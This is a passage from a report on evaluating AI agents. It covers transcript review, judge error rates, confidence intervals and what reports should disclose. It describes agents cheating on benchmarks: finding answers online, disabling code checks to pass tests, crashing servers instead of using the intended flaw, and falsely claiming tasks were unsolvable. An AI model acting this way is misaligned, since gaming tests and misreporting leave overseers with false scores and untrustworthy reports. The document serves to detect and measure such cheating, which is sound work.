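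Teams should therefore measure the fixed check's errors as well. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own published catalogue that an agent could satisfy by deleting the thing being checked. The repaired checks caught all 209 defects in the original test set but missed 23.3% of defects of a new kind.

### How evaluators review transcripts

A fixed check can't detect whether an agent cheated to reach the right result. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described how the centre searched its old test transcripts for such cases. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. An agent may find information that reveals the solution, or satisfy the grader without doing the task.

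| Benchmark | What agents did | Runs solved this way, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

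People confirmed every reported case of successful cheating, but the review tool may have missed others, so these percentages are lower bounds. CAISI also found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Agents often tried to guess Cybench answers, for example, but never succeeded.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the centre built the tool. The centre began with deliberately oversensitive reviewer models, which might flag any use of web search. People then read the flagged transcripts, removed the false alarms and refined the instructions. The reviewer models cited message numbers so that people could find the evidence quickly, and the centre kept the human labels for later tests.

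CAISI still combines verdicts from several models, and it used their disagreements to find unclear rules. The models became more reliable when given the agent's pass/fail result and the intended solution. Examples of what should and shouldn't count as cheating also helped.

Checking only flagged transcripts doesn't reveal what the tool missed. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that people also read unflagged transcripts, ideally without seeing the tool's verdicts. But reading a random sample alone isn't enough to find rare faults. If 0.1% of runs involved cheating, a random sample of 300 would have about a three in four chance of containing none.

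People also read transcripts before building a tool, to find problems that nobody thought to search for. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs near a token limit and at successes that took suspiciously few steps. In their example, a tool for detecting refusals had an F1 of 0.998 on 400 labelled samples, but reading the results revealed agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. The researchers then broadened their definition of refusal. The F1 score couldn't have revealed this gap, because the labels were based on the original definition.

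Transcript review can reveal faults in the test as well as in the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts for refusals, tool faults and typical agent failures.

### Leaderboards, monitoring and training rewards

A leaderboard that counts undecided runs as not passing, as *ShellBench* does, should also show the upper bound. If one agent's true score lies between 50% and 70% and another's between 59% and 64%, the results don't show which is better. The leaderboard can give both a rank of "1–2".

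The intervals also have to account for related tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good coding agents on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating tasks from the same project as independent produced at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of simulations. Accounting for the shared projects reduced this to 3.5%.

In production, the main question is usually whether the failure rate has changed or exceeded a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for such limits. Suppose a company will release an agent only if it fails fewer than 25% of tasks, and the company's judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes. The judge would flag 30% of runs by an agent exactly at the limit. But if the company estimated the judge's rates from 25 labelled failures and 75 labelled successes, an agent would pass the test only if the judge flagged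 fewer than about 25% of 10,000 runs. This stricter threshold keeps the chance of approving an agent at the limit to about 5%.

Checking an ordinary confidence interval every day and acting when it looks decisive makes mistakes more likely. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues that updated the interval after every run, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of trials. A method designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. This method assumes that the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same, so a team should restart it when either changes.

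For a training reward, correcting the average score doesn't help, because the agent learns from individual verdicts. The Rogan–Gladen correction can turn a 34% pass rate into 20%, but it can't identify which passes were wrong. A training report should give the judge's false positive rate at several stages of training and state whether undecided runs received zero reward or were left out. It should also evaluate the final agent with an oracle or human labels that weren't used in the reward.

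### What a report should disclose

The table shows what a report on the invented 200 runs could include.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge version | Exact model, prompt, rubric, reasoning setting and number of calls per run |
| Evidence seen | Full transcript and final database, but no screenshots |
| Agent's conditions | Tools, internet access, time limit and attempts per task |
| Coverage | 80% overall, with separate figures for each agent and task type |
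| Undecided runs | 40, of which 25 lacked evidence, 10 had conflicting evidence and 5 were judge failures |
| Handling of undecided runs | Counted as not passing, for a score of 50%; upper bound 70% |
| Judge's error rates on this agent | On decided runs, a true positive rate of about 94% and a false positive rate of about 16% |
| Corrected score | 56%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 61% for these 200 runs |
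| Human labels | 100 runs, chosen at random within each verdict and labelled by people who hadn't seen the verdicts |
| Fixed checks | A run had to pass both the database comparison and the judge |

The report should explain what the interval covers. This one reflects the choice of runs that people checked, so a claim about new tasks would need a wider interval. Fiedler also recommends reporting s − f for each agent and how much it differs between agents, with confidence intervals. If the judge is weak or its accuracy varies, the report should make a weaker claim rather than choose the correction that gives the best result.

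If the team changes the judge model, it has to measure the error rates again, as Dubois and colleagues advise for any transcript-reading tool.

The conditions an agent runs under can change what its score means. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI was running it with access. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting. If a team can't publish all its transcripts, CAISI suggests releasing a representative sample, or at least the test settings and the method of review.
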